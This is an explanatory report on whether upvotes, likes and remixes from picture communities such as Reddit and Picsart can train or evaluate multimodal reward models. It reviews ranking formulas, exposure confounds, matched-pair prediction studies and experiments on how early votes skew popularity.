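# Engagement signals from image-and-text communities as training and evaluation data for multimodal models

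## What image-and-caption communities record and how models could use it

An engagement signal is a recorded reaction to an online post, such as an upvote, a like, a comment, a view or a reuse. Communities that share pictures with short texts produce very large numbers of these signals. Researchers have tried for more than a decade to predict them from the picture and its caption. Some now use them to train or test vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text, and text-to-image models, which make an image from a written prompt.

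Developers usually teach multimodal models what people like by paying people to choose between two outputs. These choices are called preference data. An upvote looks like a similar judgement made voluntarily, but how similar it is depends on how a post gets its vote count.

Three sites show the range of these communities. Reddit is a discussion site divided into topical forums called subreddits, such as r/aww for cute animals and r/pics for almost any photograph. Flickr is a photo-sharing site, and much of the early research on image popularity used its view counts. Picsart is an image-editing platform whose members can make new edits from one another's pictures.

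### From upload to final number

Suppose someone uploads a photograph of two cats to r/aww, with a one-line title that serves as its caption. Users can vote it up or down, once each, and Reddit displays a score, which is roughly upvotes minus downvotes. Twelve upvotes and four downvotes make a score of 8. (The site hides the exact totals to frustrate spammers.)

The first people to see a new post are mostly the few users who sort a forum by newest. Other users see it only when the ranking places it in front of them. Glenski, Pennycuff and Weninger (2017), in *Consumers and Curators*, logged a year of activity by 309 registered Reddit users who had installed a browser extension. Those users changed the default order in only 3% of page loads, and chose "new" in about two thirds of those cases.

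Stoddard (2015), in *Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators*, gives the formula by which Reddit then ordered posts within a subreddit:

hot score = log₁₀(upvotes − downvotes) − age in minutes / 750

A post that is 750 minutes (12.5 hours) old needs ten times the net votes of a brand-new post to rank equally, so a new post with 10 net votes ties with a 12.5-hour-old post with 100. The logarithm also gives early votes more weight, since going from 1 to 10 net votes raises a post as much as going from 10 to 100.

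Position then determines much of a post's exposure, meaning how many people were shown it and in what position. Stoddard studied articles on Hacker News, a similar site for technology links, that entered the main ranking with exactly 3 upvotes and within 30 minutes of submission. Which page they landed on depended on what else happened to be there at that moment. Articles that began on the first page finished with a median of 35 upvotes, compared with 5 for the second page and 4 for the third.

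A randomized experiment also supports this. *The Ranking Effect* (Chan, Saha and colleagues, 2025) showed 585 people screenshots of r/popular, Reddit's site-wide trending feed, with the same ten posts rotated through different ranks. Participants picked up to three posts they wanted to read more about, then rated some of them. Moving a post from the top to somewhere between sixth and tenth cut its odds of being picked by about 40%. Because the posts stayed the same while their ranks changed, this difference must come from rank. Ratings of a post's relevance, trustworthiness and quality did not change significantly with rank, and fewer than 5% of participants named position as a reason for their choices. However, the participants were paid and saw only still images of a feed, and picking a post to read is different from upvoting it.

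On the live site the gap is wider. Users in Glenski and colleagues' study were about four times as likely to interact with the top post as with the tenth, though some of that gap must exist because better posts had risen. Chan, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media*, recorded r/popular every two minutes for eleven months. They found that posts with more recent votes and comments tended to stay longer and climb the feed, while higher-ranked posts gathered comments faster. Their data are observational and cannot separate the effect of engagement on rank from the effect of rank on engagement, but together the two patterns are what one would expect if votes raise rank, higher rank increases exposure, and exposure brings more votes. Cumulative advantage is the process by which posts that are ahead early gain further votes because they are ahead.

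After some hours, the post falls in the ranking because of its age. Posts in that audit spent an average of about six hours in the top 100 of r/popular. The score settles, and a researcher who later collects the post finds the image, caption and score, but no record of who saw the post or where it appeared on the page.

Reconstructing that history has become harder. In 2014, Stoddard's formula applied to everyone who opened a given subreddit. Reddit has since switched its default home ordering, "Best", from using votes, age and time spent in a community to personalizing the feed with machine learning, according to a company statement quoted by Social Media Today. Two users who open the home page at the same minute may now see quite different posts. Clubic's *La refonte de Reddit va en décevoir beaucoup* (2026) reported that in April 2026 Reddit also removed r/all, the less filtered of its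 two site-wide feeds, and kept r/popular.

### The effort and motive behind each signal

A view takes almost no effort, and a person may produce one just by scrolling past a post. Meta's *ranking and content*, a page on how the company orders its Feed, classes viewing as an implicit signal and liking, commenting and resharing as explicit signals. Meta uses both kinds to predict what a user will find meaningful.

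A like takes one tap and can mean "this is beautiful", "I am your friend" or "I saw this". An upvote on Reddit also takes one tap, but it helps decide what other people see, and users can downvote too. In a study by Glenski and colleagues, users voted on 41,540 posts and had opened neither the content nor the comments of 73% of them beforehand. Many votes are therefore based on a headline, which is more worrying for a news article than for a photograph, where a thumbnail may be enough for a fair judgement.

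Voters are also a minority. About half of the users in the same logs voted in fewer than 1% of their interactions. Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, complained in December 2025 that r/popular amplified content from the most active users, according to IBTimes UK's *Thousands Of Redditors React As Reddit Boss Declares r/popular 'Sucks'* (2025). A score therefore reflects the taste of the people who vote, not that of the much larger number who only look.

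Commenting takes more effort than voting, and comments can be hostile. *Evolution of Reddit* (2014) treats the score as a proxy for how users perceive a post, total votes as a proxy for attention, and the number of comments as a proxy for the desire to discuss it. A blurry photograph with an infuriating caption could get a low score but a large number of comments. In the r/popular audit, roughly a fifth of the comments on a typical post were either marked as toxic by a classifier or missing from the archive, presumably because a moderator or bot had removed them.

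Reuse takes more effort than other forms of engagement. Picsart counts "remixes", the number of times other members have used an image in their own edits. *Social Reward* (Isajanyan, Shatveryan and colleagues, 2024) treats remixing as active involvement, and likes and views as passive. The motive is also narrower, because people remix what they can use. A plain floral background may therefore get more remixes than a striking portrait that leaves nothing to add.

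The extra effort some signals take filters out some careless reactions, but it also makes those signals rarer and ties them to more specific purposes, so none of the five is best overall.

### Exposure times rate

All of these counts share one piece of arithmetic:

engagement = exposure × rate of reaction

Here, exposure is the number of people who saw a post, and the rate is the share of them who reacted. If 10,000 people see post A and 2% like it, it gets 200 likes. If 1,000 people see post B and 8% like it, it gets 80. Sorting the posts by likes would put A first, which is the wrong order because viewers were four times as likely to like B.

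Outsiders can usually see how many votes a post received but not how many people viewed it. Stoddard points out that an article with 5 votes may have had 5 viewers or 500. He borrows a model from research on search engines, in which a user examines slot j of a page with probability pⱼ and, having examined it, votes for item i with probability qᵢ. The chance of a vote is therefore pⱼ × qᵢ. A single snapshot of the page cannot separate the two factors. But each post moves through many slots during its life, and each slot holds many posts, so a regression on repeated snapshots (he took one every ten minutes) can estimate the effects of slot and item separately.

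After removing the effect of exposure in this way, Stoddard found that popularity on both sites followed his measure of quality more closely than he had expected. This supports using engagement data. But he defines quality as the score a post would have received if equal numbers of people had seen each post without social cues, and he acknowledges that this definition does not suit every kind of article.

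Stoddard describes a 2013 study by Gilbert, which found that over half of the popular image submissions on Reddit were reposts of earlier ones. The same picture might get no upvotes when first posted and thousands on its second or third posting. Since the image is the same, the difference must come from the title, the timing, the audience or luck.

Dividing likes by views only partly solves the problem, because the rate also depends on who sees the post. A cat picture might get likes from 8% of a cat forum's subscribers who see it but only 2% of strangers. An author's loyal followers increase both the number of views and the share of viewers who like the post. Anything other than the content that changes a post's engagement is a confounder.

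A more common remedy is to compare posts whose exposure should be similar. If two posts had equal exposure and similar audiences, the one with more likes also has the higher rate, even if the exposure is unknown. *Cats and Captions vs. Creators and the Clock* (Hessel, Lee and Mimno, 2017) pairs Reddit posts submitted to the same forum at nearly the same time. In one pair, two captioned cat pictures were submitted to r/aww 13 seconds apart, and one received over 1,600 upvotes while the other received fewer than 20. The matched timing rules out the hour of the day as an explanation, but one post could still have been lucky in its first few votes.

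### From a comparison to a trained model

Pairs are also the form in which developers feed preferences to a model. A reward model is a model trained to give higher scores to outputs that people preferred. For a text-to-image system it takes a prompt and an image and returns a single number, r. Training starts from pairs in which one item is marked as preferred, and the standard assumption is that

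P(preferred item wins) = σ(r(preferred) − r(other))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. Training then adjusts the model to make the following loss small, on average, over all pairs:

loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(other))

If the model scores both items equally, the probability is one half and the loss is 0.69. The loss falls to 0.13 if the model scores the preferred item 2 points higher, and rises to 2.13, with a larger correction to the model, if it scores that item 2 points lower. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 100 to every score would not change it. In this basic form, the loss also doesn't depend on the margin of victory, so a pair that finished 1,600 to 20 counts as much as one that finished 40 to 20.

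With engagement data, "preferred" means "got more likes", and the formula has no term for how the likes came about. The harm this does depends on the kind of error. Suppose people who saw A and B side by side would choose A 80% of the time, and luck with ranking reverses one label in five at random. A then wins 68% of the recorded pairs (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). The fitted gap between their scores shrinks from 1.39 to 0.75, but A stays ahead, and more data will make the estimate steadier.

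Errors that correlate with content are much worse. If accounts with huge followings mostly post glossy studio shots, those shots will win pairs because of the followings, and the reward model will learn to score gloss highly. More pairs from the same site would only make the model more confident in this error.

A trained reward model can filter outputs or training data, for example by picking the best of twenty images made from one prompt or discarding low-scoring items from a training set. It can also guide fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, by providing the scores that an image generator is trained to raise. Finally, it can rank generators by their average scores on the same prompts. The reward model's mistakes matter most in fine-tuning, because the generator learns to produce whatever raises the score, including images that the reward model overrates. With enough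 fine-tuning, the score keeps rising while whatever it was meant to measure stops improving, which is known as overoptimization.

### Four uses, and why developers want them

Engagement can serve as a reward by determining which items are preferred over others in a model like the one above. Isajanyan and colleagues use Picsart's remix counts this way.

Researchers can also train a model to predict how people react to a post, in the hope that this teaches it something about the content. Singh, Baths and Shah (2024), in *Teaching Human Behavior Improves Content Understanding Abilities of VLMs*, trained a vision-language model to predict likes, views and comments for 400,000 images and 330,000 videos from Reddit and YouTube.

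A conditioning label is a tag attached to each training example, such as "high score" or "low score". The generator learns what tends to accompany each tag, and a user later requests output with the "high score" tag. This method keeps low-scoring posts in the training data because training requires examples of both tags.

The last use is evaluation. A developer holds back pairs of posts and measures how often a model picks the one that became more popular. This rate is called pairwise accuracy, and random guessing gives 50%. Hessel and colleagues built their Reddit pairs for this kind of test.

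Engagement data is available at a larger scale than paid judgements. The Picsart dataset has about 3 million image pairs drawn from 1.5 million users, whereas ImageReward, a well-known set of paid judgements, has 137,000 pairs from 24 annotators. Engagement data also costs little to collect. Singh and colleagues call the gain from behavioural data "essentially free-lunch", because websites collect likes and comments by default. The reactions also come from people who were looking at pictures for their own reasons and had no annotation guidelines to follow.

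Data from these communities takes work to clean, and access now costs money. Singh and colleagues began with 5 million Reddit posts and 2.2 million YouTube videos and kept 730,000 items in all. Reddit began charging developers for its data interface in 2023, licensed its posts to OpenAI in 2024 and is in court with Anthropic and Perplexity over alleged unlawful use of its data, according to MacRumors' *Reddit Starts Blocking Mobile Website, Pushing Users to App Instead* (2026). Google reportedly pays Reddit $60 million a year (IBTimes UK, *Why Reddit Stock Is Dropping*). Reddit will end its RSS feeds on 13 November 2026 and close its public interface in March 2027, according to Dawn.fi's *Reddit lakkauttaa RSS-syötteet ja sulkee julkisen API-rajapintansa* (2026). A platform that trains on its own users' reactions avoids these problems and can also log exposure, data that outsiders mostly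 cannot get even by paying.

The value of these signals depends on three things. The first is whether engagement reflects the content of a post or mostly its exposure and its author. The second is whether engagement that does reflect content agrees with what people choose when asked to compare two items. The third is whether giving people more of what they engage with serves them, judged by their own considered view or by measured outcomes. Meeting one of these conditions does not imply meeting the next. For example, a picture that makes people furious may get all its comments because of its content, but lose a side-by-side comparison to almost anything and leave the people who commented worse off for having seen it.

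## Content, posting time and author on Reddit picture forums

Hessel and colleagues tried to determine how much of a post's score comes from the post itself. They studied six forums in which a typical post is one image with a caption of about ten words. The two largest, r/pics and r/aww, are general forums with about 2.5 million and 950,000 submissions hosted on Imgur, then the usual place to store pictures for Reddit. The other four, r/cats, r/MakeupAddiction, r/FoodPorn (photographs of food) and r/RedditLaqueristas (painted fingernails), had between 39,000 and 100,000 each. The posts run from Reddit's early years to February 2014, and the matched pairs drawn from them include the two cat pictures submitted 13 seconds apart.

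Narrow forums are a harder test than a general photo site. Khosla and colleagues found that on Flickr, swimsuits and revolvers predict high view counts, while spatulas and plungers predict low ones. Nearly every picture in r/cats contains a cat, so a model has to tell an appealing cat picture from a dull one.

### Scores by hour, weekday and year

The mean score of posts submitted to r/aww was about 64 around 6 AM Eastern time and about 93 around 7 AM. It peaked at about 9 AM and was much lower by noon. Weekend posts did better than weekday posts in r/aww, r/pics and r/cats. In r/MakeupAddiction, scores fell sharply on Tuesdays, possibly because of "Text Tuesdays", when the forum allowed only text posts. Average scores also rose over the years, and Reddit later replaced its method of computing them.

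Because scores depend partly on posting time, a model trained on raw scores would partly learn what kinds of pictures people post at different times of day. Lakkaraju, McAuley and Leskovec (2013), in *What's in a name?*, corrected for this by dividing each score by the forum's average for that hour of the day, so a result of 2 means twice the usual score. Hessel and colleagues considered a more local correction, dividing each score by the mean score of posts in the surrounding hour, but rejected it.

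Their main objection is that a few very popular posts dominate the mean. Suppose ten posts go up in one hour, and nine finish with a score of 10 while the tenth finishes with 910. The mean is 100, so dividing by it gives each of the nine a normalized score of 0.1. If ten posts in the next hour all finish with 10, each gets a normalized score of 1. The labels of these nineteen posts differ by a factor of ten, even though their raw scores are the same, because a very popular post went up in the first hour.

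A one-hour window is also too long for a busy forum, as the jump between 6 and 7 AM shows, and too short for a quiet one. In r/FoodPorn, only 44% of posts had at least five posts in the window to average over. Pooling the same hour over many days gives a more stable mean, but it combines posts from different days of the week and from years as far apart as 2010 and 2013. Taking logarithms reduces the effect of very popular posts, and this worked for Flickr views, but Hessel and colleagues argue that any single transformation would distort some subreddits differently from others.

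### Matching posts in time

They stopped correcting scores and only asked which of two posts did better. They first removed animated images, albums, posts with a score below 2 and, as far as they could detect them, all copies of any image that appeared more than once. Within each forum they then paired posts submitted close together, using a greedy procedure that kept the time gaps small. In r/aww and r/pics, the gap was at most 30 seconds and averaged 15 seconds. Average gaps were longer in quieter forums: 7 minutes in r/cats, 14 in r/RedditLaqueristas, 24 in r/MakeupAddiction and 53 in r/FoodPorn.

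The higher score in each pair also had to be at least 20 points above the lower one and at least twice as large. Scores of 45 and 20 would qualify, but 300 and 200 would not because the ratio is below two, nor would 30 and 12 because the gap is under 20 points. This left about 44,000 pairs from r/pics, 33,000 from r/aww and between 8,000 and 15,000 from each of the other forums.

Independent evidence suggests that small gaps in score carry little information. For *GuessTheKarma*, Glenski, Stoddard and colleagues (2018) built an online game in which people saw pairs of Reddit images with their titles and chose the one they liked better. The higher-scoring image was the majority choice in only 68% of pairs. The figure was close to 90% when one image came from the top 5% of its forum and the other from the bottom half, although the game contained few such pairs. The exact minimum gap seems not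 to matter much, because Hessel and colleagues got similar results in most experiments when they lowered it from 20 to 4.

To check that they had removed the effect of posting time, they tried to predict winners from timing alone. Always picking the earlier post was right between 48.6% and 51.7% of the time, and a small neural network given the minute, hour, weekday and year of both posts did no better. Posting time therefore no longer helps to predict the winner, even in r/FoodPorn, where the time gaps are wide, although luck in the first few votes can still affect the result.

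The researchers did not pair posts by the same author, because at least 75% of r/pics submissions came from people who had deleted their accounts or posted only once, and Reddit made most accounts wait several minutes between posts. Instead, they compared how well an author's history and a post's content each predict the winner.

### A linear model of the winner

The model that makes the predictions is simple:

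ŷ = wᵀ(f(x₁) − f(x₂))

Here f(x) turns a post into a list of numbers, such as whether each word occurs in the caption, and w holds one weight for each number. A positive result means the model picks the first post. In the caption-only model for r/aww, "saved" had a weight of 0.50 and "sleepy" a weight of −0.58. If two captions were identical except that the first contained "saved" where the second contained "sleepy", the first post would score 0.50 − (−0.58) = 1.08 higher.

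Training used a hinge loss, which in its standard form is max(0, 1 − m), where m is how far the model scores the real winner above the other post. A lead of 1.08 gives a loss of 0, a lead of 0.3 gives 0.7, and trailing by 0.5 gives 1.5. Once the winner is ahead by 1, the pair stops influencing the weights. Because the formula subtracts one post's value from the other's, the same weights also give any single post a score, wᵀf(x). Developers could use this score to rate new posts individually, much as they use a reward model.

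For images, the researchers compared simple measures of colour, edges and layout with two neural networks that other teams had trained to recognize objects. They kept the better network, ResNet50, fixed and used Reddit data to learn only the weights on top of it. For captions, recording only which words occurred worked about as well as using networks that processed the words in order. The author features covered how active a person had been in the forum, how they took part, and how well their earlier contributions had done. The researchers measured this past success by the share of a person's earlier posts and comments that had earned more than 5, 10, 50 or 100 upvotes.

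Pairwise accuracy, in percent, was as follows. The human figures come from a separate and much smaller set of pairs.

| Basis for the choice | r/aww | r/pics | r/cats | r/MakeupAddiction | r/FoodPorn | r/RedditLaqueristas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posting times | 50.2 | 50.2 | 50.7 | 50.4 | 49.7 | 50.6 |
| Author history | 56.3 | 55.3 | 54.6 | 60.9 | 56.0 | 68.4 |
| Caption words | 59.7 | 58.6 | 59.5 | 63.0 | 57.6 | 60.8 |
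| Image (ResNet50) | 64.8 | 60.0 | 62.6 | 64.9 | 65.2 | 64.2 |
| Image and caption | 67.1 | 62.7 | 65.9 | 67.7 | 65.8 | 66.4 |
| Human guesses | 60.0 | 63.6 | 59.6 | 62.2 | 72.7 | 67.2 |

Image and caption together predicted the winner better than author history in five of the six forums, by more than eleven points in r/cats. The image alone predicted better than the caption alone in every forum, but only with a deep network, as measures of colour, edges and layout never got above 56.5%. Adding the caption to the image helped in every forum except r/FoodPorn, where the gain was within the margin of error.

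Luck can limit how accurately a model predicts which post in a pair will be more popular. If luck reversed the result in one pair out of five, a model that always found the more appealing post would be right only 80% of the time. Each of these pairs ran once, so nobody knows how far 67% is below the highest possible accuracy. An accuracy of 67% therefore does not mean that content accounts for two thirds of popularity.

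### How well people guess

Hessel and colleagues also showed people 20 pairs of posts from each forum and asked which post in each pair would get more upvotes. Across 1,400 judgements, accuracy ranged from 59.6% for r/cats to 72.7% for r/FoodPorn, give or take about 6 points. Some people relied on the quality of the photograph and others on their idea of what does well on the forum ("Easy. Desserts always win"). In one pair, 83% wrongly chose a cute rabbit, which had scored 10, over an out-of-focus duck captioned "My brother got a duck yesterday", which had scored 115.

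*GuessTheKarma* gives a firmer figure because it collected 20,674 judgements on 400 image pairs from eight forums. After picking a favourite, players guessed which image had scored higher, and they were right 60.6% of the time. Their favourite had scored higher only 54% of the time, so people know something about the crowd's preferences beyond their own taste. Regular use of Reddit did not measurably improve the guesses, as players who followed the relevant forum were right 62.8% of the time, compared with 63.5% for those who did not use Reddit.

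The trained model's 67% in r/aww is higher than these human figures, though the pairs differ and the model was trained on thousands of labelled examples. Image features for golden retrievers and labradors were associated with high scores in r/aww, and those for terriers and tabby cats with low ones. In captions, "wife", "roommate" and "cancer" predicted success and "nap" predicted failure. These patterns come from the content and reflect what the forum's voters reward. But a captioning model trained to raise this score would be rewarded for mentioning an illness, whether or not there had been one.

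### The nail-art forum

On r/RedditLaqueristas, predictions based on author history were correct 68.4% of the time, compared with 66.4% for predictions based on the image and caption. Predictions based only on how well the author's earlier contributions had done were correct 67.3% of the time.

The forum is small and has regulars. Some of its members, and some in r/MakeupAddiction, display a tag beside their name, usually with a link to their Instagram profile, so readers can recognize them and may already follow them elsewhere. In r/aww and r/cats, by contrast, about 60% of submissions came from people who posted there at most three times, which is rarely enough to become well known.

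An author's good record on the nail-art forum could reflect skill, familiarity with the forum or a following, so it does not show that voters reward fame. A person who paints nails well will have a good record and go on posting good nails. Experience could have a similar effect, since someone's fifth to tenth submission to the forum tended to do better than their first, perhaps because they had learned to light a hand properly or had found out what the others liked. Hessel and colleagues say that they cannot separate status from experience.

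The content figures have the same weakness, because an image model can recognize a well-known member's style, so its predictions may partly reflect that member's following. The 66.4% accuracy for image and caption is therefore an upper estimate of the content's own contribution, as far as this model could measure it.

### One image under many titles

Another way to isolate the post is to hold the image fixed. Hessel and colleagues tried to discard every reposted picture, while Lakkaraju and colleagues used only reposted ones. They collected 132,307 submissions of 16,736 images, so each image was posted about eight times on average, usually under a new title and often in another forum. A drawing of a bear riding Abraham Lincoln was posted 25 times. Four of those posts used some variation of the title "'Merica!", and only one of the four succeeded.

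Their model first predicts how a submission should do without its title:

predicted popularity = β + φ · exp(−sum of penalties)

β and φ are fitted separately for each image. Each earlier posting adds a penalty equal to λ × (how popular that posting was) / (days since it went up), where λ depends on which forum the earlier posting was in and on whether the new one is in the same forum. Take λ = 0.5 and an earlier posting that did four times as well as the forum's average. Two days later the penalty is 1 and the second term shrinks to 37% of its full size. After twenty days the penalty is 0.1 and the term is back at 90%. A hit in a big forum usually spoiled an image's chances in smaller ones, while an image that had done well in a small forum could still succeed in a big one.

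The researchers then treated whatever this model failed to predict as the effect of the title. They tested their models on scores, total votes and numbers of comments, and measured success by R², the share of the variation in popularity that a model accounts for. Averaged over all tests, R² was 0.556 for the model without titles, 0.639 with titles added and 0.139 for titles alone. Successful titles used the forum's vocabulary but differed from earlier titles for the same picture.

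Lakkaraju and colleagues conclude that good content "speaks for itself", but their own baselines suggest this is too strong. A model that only gave each image its own level of popularity and assumed the same decline with each reposting had an average R² of 0.071. Adding which forums the image had already appeared in, and how long ago, raised this to 0.494. For reposts, an image's history mattered far more than its general appeal. Someone had thought each of these images worth reposting, so the dullest ones were probably missing, which would make content look less important than it is among new posts.

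They also tested their title model on the live site. For each of 85 images, they posted one title that the model rated highly and one that it rated poorly, at about the same time. The posts with good titles received a total score of 10,959, and those with bad titles received 3,438. But the two versions went to different communities, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the title. A few high-scoring posts can also skew these totals, as they can an hourly mean. Two of the well-titled posts reached Reddit's front page and could account for much of the difference.

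Weissburg, Kumar and Dhillon (2022), in *Judging a book by its cover*, tested titles again on posts from 2017. They paired posts made within 30 minutes of each other, using the 2017 study's method and its rule about score gaps, and gave a small neural network only the titles. The network picked the higher-scoring post 60.9% of the time in r/aww and 61.8% in r/pics, slightly better than captions had done on the older posts. In r/relationships, where people ask for advice in long written posts, it reached 75.6%.

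Prediction accuracy from titles alone overstates the effect of good wording, because titles also convey content that affects votes. A title may mention the puppy in the picture, and a title in r/relationships summarizes the story that people are voting on. The study also did not control for authors, on the grounds that Reddit has no strong system of followers. That assumption is reasonable for r/aww but does not hold for the nail-art forum.

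### Drift in a forum's taste

All the accuracies in the table come from pairs drawn at random from the same years as the training data. Anyone using such a model would apply it to future posts, so Hessel and colleagues also set aside 1,000 pairs per forum from after the training period and tested each model on them once.

Content still predicted better than author history in r/aww, r/pics, r/cats and r/FoodPorn. In r/pics, content scored 66.0% and author history 51.0%. Author history kept a slight lead in r/RedditLaqueristas, 66.0% to 65.4%, and moved just ahead in r/MakeupAddiction, 63.1% to 62.7%. With 1,000 pairs, the sampling error is about 3 points either way, so the results for these two forums are best read as ties.

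Accuracy fell more in r/MakeupAddiction, where the model using image and caption went from 67.7% to 62.7% on the later pairs and lost 28% of its advantage over guessing. The later posts covered ten months, and the pairs the model got right were on average 11 days closer to the training data than those it got wrong. This would be expected if the forum's taste had been moving away from what the model had learned. The evidence is thin, though, and the researchers do not claim statistical significance for all the models in which they saw the pattern. In r/pics and r/cats, accuracy on the later pairs rose.

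r/pics may have changed more slowly. Weissburg and colleagues looked at the words to which their network gave the most weight there and found "married", "diet", "lbs" and "diagnosed", where one might expect words about landscapes or beauty. They suggest that a forum for photographs had turned into one for personal stories with a photograph attached. They had only one year of posts and were comparing them with the forum's description of itself, so they inferred the change without measuring it. If they are right, a reward model trained on r/pics votes from 2012 would need fresh votes before it could judge a picture by the taste of 2017.

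### What newer models have changed

ResNet50 is an old network trained to sort photographs into a thousand categories, 120 of them dog breeds, which suited r/aww unusually well. It was not trained to read words inside a picture, which rules out most memes. The 2017 model also just concatenated the image and caption features, so it could not represent a joke that depends on both, such as a grand caption under a blurry duck. Current vision-language models can read text in images and relate an image to its caption, so they would probably extract more from the same posts.

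*The Influence of Text Variation on User Engagement in Cross-Platform Content Sharing* (Hu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) compares pairs of Reddit posts that shared YouTube videos in the same forum within 30 minutes of each other. In some pairs both posts linked to the same video, and in others the videos were in the same category and had similar view counts. In a third group, the more successful post's video had no more views than the other's. About 86,000 pairs remained after filtering. BERT, a language model from 2018, picked the more successful post 74% of the time after fine-tuning on such pairs. OpenAI's GPT-4o, used as an automatic judge, did only slightly better than chance.

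This suggests that general ability is a poor substitute for examples of what a particular crowd has voted for. The finding that regular Reddit users did not guess better than strangers is consistent with this. The result is weak evidence about pictures, because both models received only titles. GPT-4o is a 2024 model, and newer ones may do better. The 74% also does not measure the effect of wording alone, since most of the paired titles described different videos.

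*Benchmarking Multi-Modal Graph-based Social Media Popularity Prediction* (Sahu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) predicts the final score itself, without matched pairs, in three Reddit forums and on the social network Bluesky. Its own model combines the text and timing of a post and its early replies with the opening image and the author's follower count. Removing the text raised the model's error on scores by 16.5% on average in r/Gaming and r/Futurology, the two forums with images. Removing the image had the smallest effect of any removal tested. These findings are not directly comparable with the 2017 result, which they seem to reverse, because the forums are different (people go to r/Futurology to debate the future) and "text" here includes the words of the replies as well as the post.

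Early replies improved score predictions a good deal. In r/Futurology, the error fell from 5.00 with the opening post alone to 2.75 with the first three hours of discussion. In r/Gaming, it fell from 5.07 to 4.07 with the first ninety minutes. The 2.75 and 4.07 figures exclude threads that had already ended. Some of the gain must come from readers noticing qualities in the post that the model missed, and some probably comes from cumulative advantage, since early replies show which posts had already got ahead.

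Sahu and colleagues also tested multimodal language models, with and without fine-tuning, and their own much more specialized model beat all of them. But their main comparison used Bluesky data, which contain no images. It therefore tested how well the models forecast numbers from a thread of text, not whether they could pick the better of two pictures.

*Early Multimodal Prediction of Cross-Lingual Meme Virality on Reddit* (2025) compares memes by template, type of cultural reference, target audience and topic, which are categories that an object recognizer lacks. The most direct test would be to give a current vision-language model the original time-matched pairs, once with no examples and once after fine-tuning. However, those posts are more than twelve years old, and the training data of a model trained on large parts of the web may already include them and their comments. Using new pairs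 posted after the model's training data ends would avoid this problem and also show whether what the model learned about r/aww still holds.

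## Experiments on how early votes change final popularity

Each matched pair of Reddit posts ran only once, so an early lead followed by a large total could reflect either a better post or a luckier one. Researchers have separated the two by running the same contest several times with different people, or by casting the early votes themselves at random.

### Eight copies of one music chart

In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) set up a website, Music Lab, that offered 48 songs by almost unknown bands. Its 14,341 participants, most of whom came from a site popular with American teenagers, could play any song, rated it from one to five stars and then chose whether to download it. The researchers randomly assigned a fifth of the participants to an independent group, which saw only the names of the bands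 and songs. They assigned the rest to one of eight "worlds", where participants could also see how often earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. Every song began with zero downloads in every world.

The two experiments each had about 1,400 people in the independent group and 700 in each world. In the first, every participant saw the songs in random order. In the second, people in the eight worlds saw them listed from most to least downloaded, much like posts in a feed.

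In both experiments, downloads were more concentrated on a few songs in all eight worlds than in the independent group. Which songs were most popular also varied between worlds. To measure this variation, the researchers calculated each song's share of downloads in each world and averaged the differences between pairs of worlds. For example, if a song had 6% of the downloads in one world and 2% in another, the difference would be 4 percentage points.

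Groups this small would differ somewhat by chance, since each world in the second experiment produced only about 1,000 downloads across 48 songs. The researchers therefore split the independent group in half at random 1,000 times and measured how much the halves differed. The worlds differed more than the halves did, and the difference was larger in the second experiment. The second experiment changed both the order of the songs and the prominence of the counts, so it cannot show which mattered more. Its participants were also different (74% female, compared with 36% in the first), although Salganik and colleagues doubt that this had much effect.

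The independent group's choices serve as a measure of quality, meaning what this audience liked when nobody could see anyone else's downloads. Its favorite songs never did very badly in any world, and its least favorite never became big hits. Songs in between could have almost any result. The best songs also varied most in their share of downloads, so the size of a hit was hard to predict even for songs the independent group liked. This is a reason to be careful with models meant to predict the score itself.

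Stoddard cites a later analysis of the same data by Krumme and colleagues (2012), who found that the download counts affected which songs people played but not whether they downloaded a song after playing it. If that is right, popularity mostly brought songs more listeners and did little to change what listeners thought of them.

### Random votes on comments

Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) ran the experiment in *Social influence bias* on a social news site that they could not name for legal reasons. Over five months, they randomly gave some of 101,281 new comments a first up-vote or down-vote. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Science Shows How Reddit Users Are Like Sheep*, 4,049 comments got an up-vote and 95,290 got neither, which leaves about 1,900 that got a down-vote.

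A fake up-vote made the next person to see a comment 32% more likely to vote it up, and comments given one finished with average ratings 25% higher than untouched comments, MIT News reported. A fake down-vote drew more down-votes, but it drew even more up-votes from people who apparently thought the comment deserved better, so down-voted comments ended up with about the same ratings as untouched ones. The effect of the up-votes lasted for the full five months, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Problem With Online Ratings*.

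In *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, Taylor (2013) concludes that at least part of the effect of fake up-votes on comments came from changed opinions. The fake votes brought more attention and more voting, but they also raised the proportion of up-votes among the same kinds of people. He and his co-authors found little evidence that the up-voted comments had simply attracted people who like everything. This differs from what Krumme and colleagues found for songs. A song takes minutes to judge and a comment takes seconds, so the two audiences may have used the popularity numbers differently.

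The effect also depended on the topic. Up-votes led to further up-votes in politics, business, and culture and society, but the researchers found no such effect in economics, IT, general news or "fun". Cat pictures are presumably closest to "fun", so early up-votes may distort scores less in communities like r/aww. However, the roughly 4,000 up-voted comments were spread over seven topics, so each topic had few comments and a moderate effect could easily have gone unnoticed.

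### Random votes on Reddit

That site listed comments chronologically, so an extra vote could not move a comment to a better position, as it can on Reddit. In *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, Glenski and Weninger (2016) ran a program between September 2013 and January 2014 that picked the newest post on Reddit every two minutes and gave it an up-vote, a down-vote or nothing, with equal probability. The vote came after a random delay of up to an hour, and the program recorded the score four days later. The researchers then subtracted their own vote, so any remaining difference came from other people. The experiment covered 93,019 posts.

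Under Reddit's ranking formula at the time, going from 1 to 2 net votes raised a post's ranking value as much as submitting it almost four hours later (log₁₀(2) × 750 ≈ 226 minutes), while going from 100 to 101 raised it only as much as submitting it about three minutes later.

One random up-vote raised the average final score by 11%, and one random down-vote lowered it by 5%. A few huge scores can distort averages, but the differences also appeared in tests that compare only the order of the scores.

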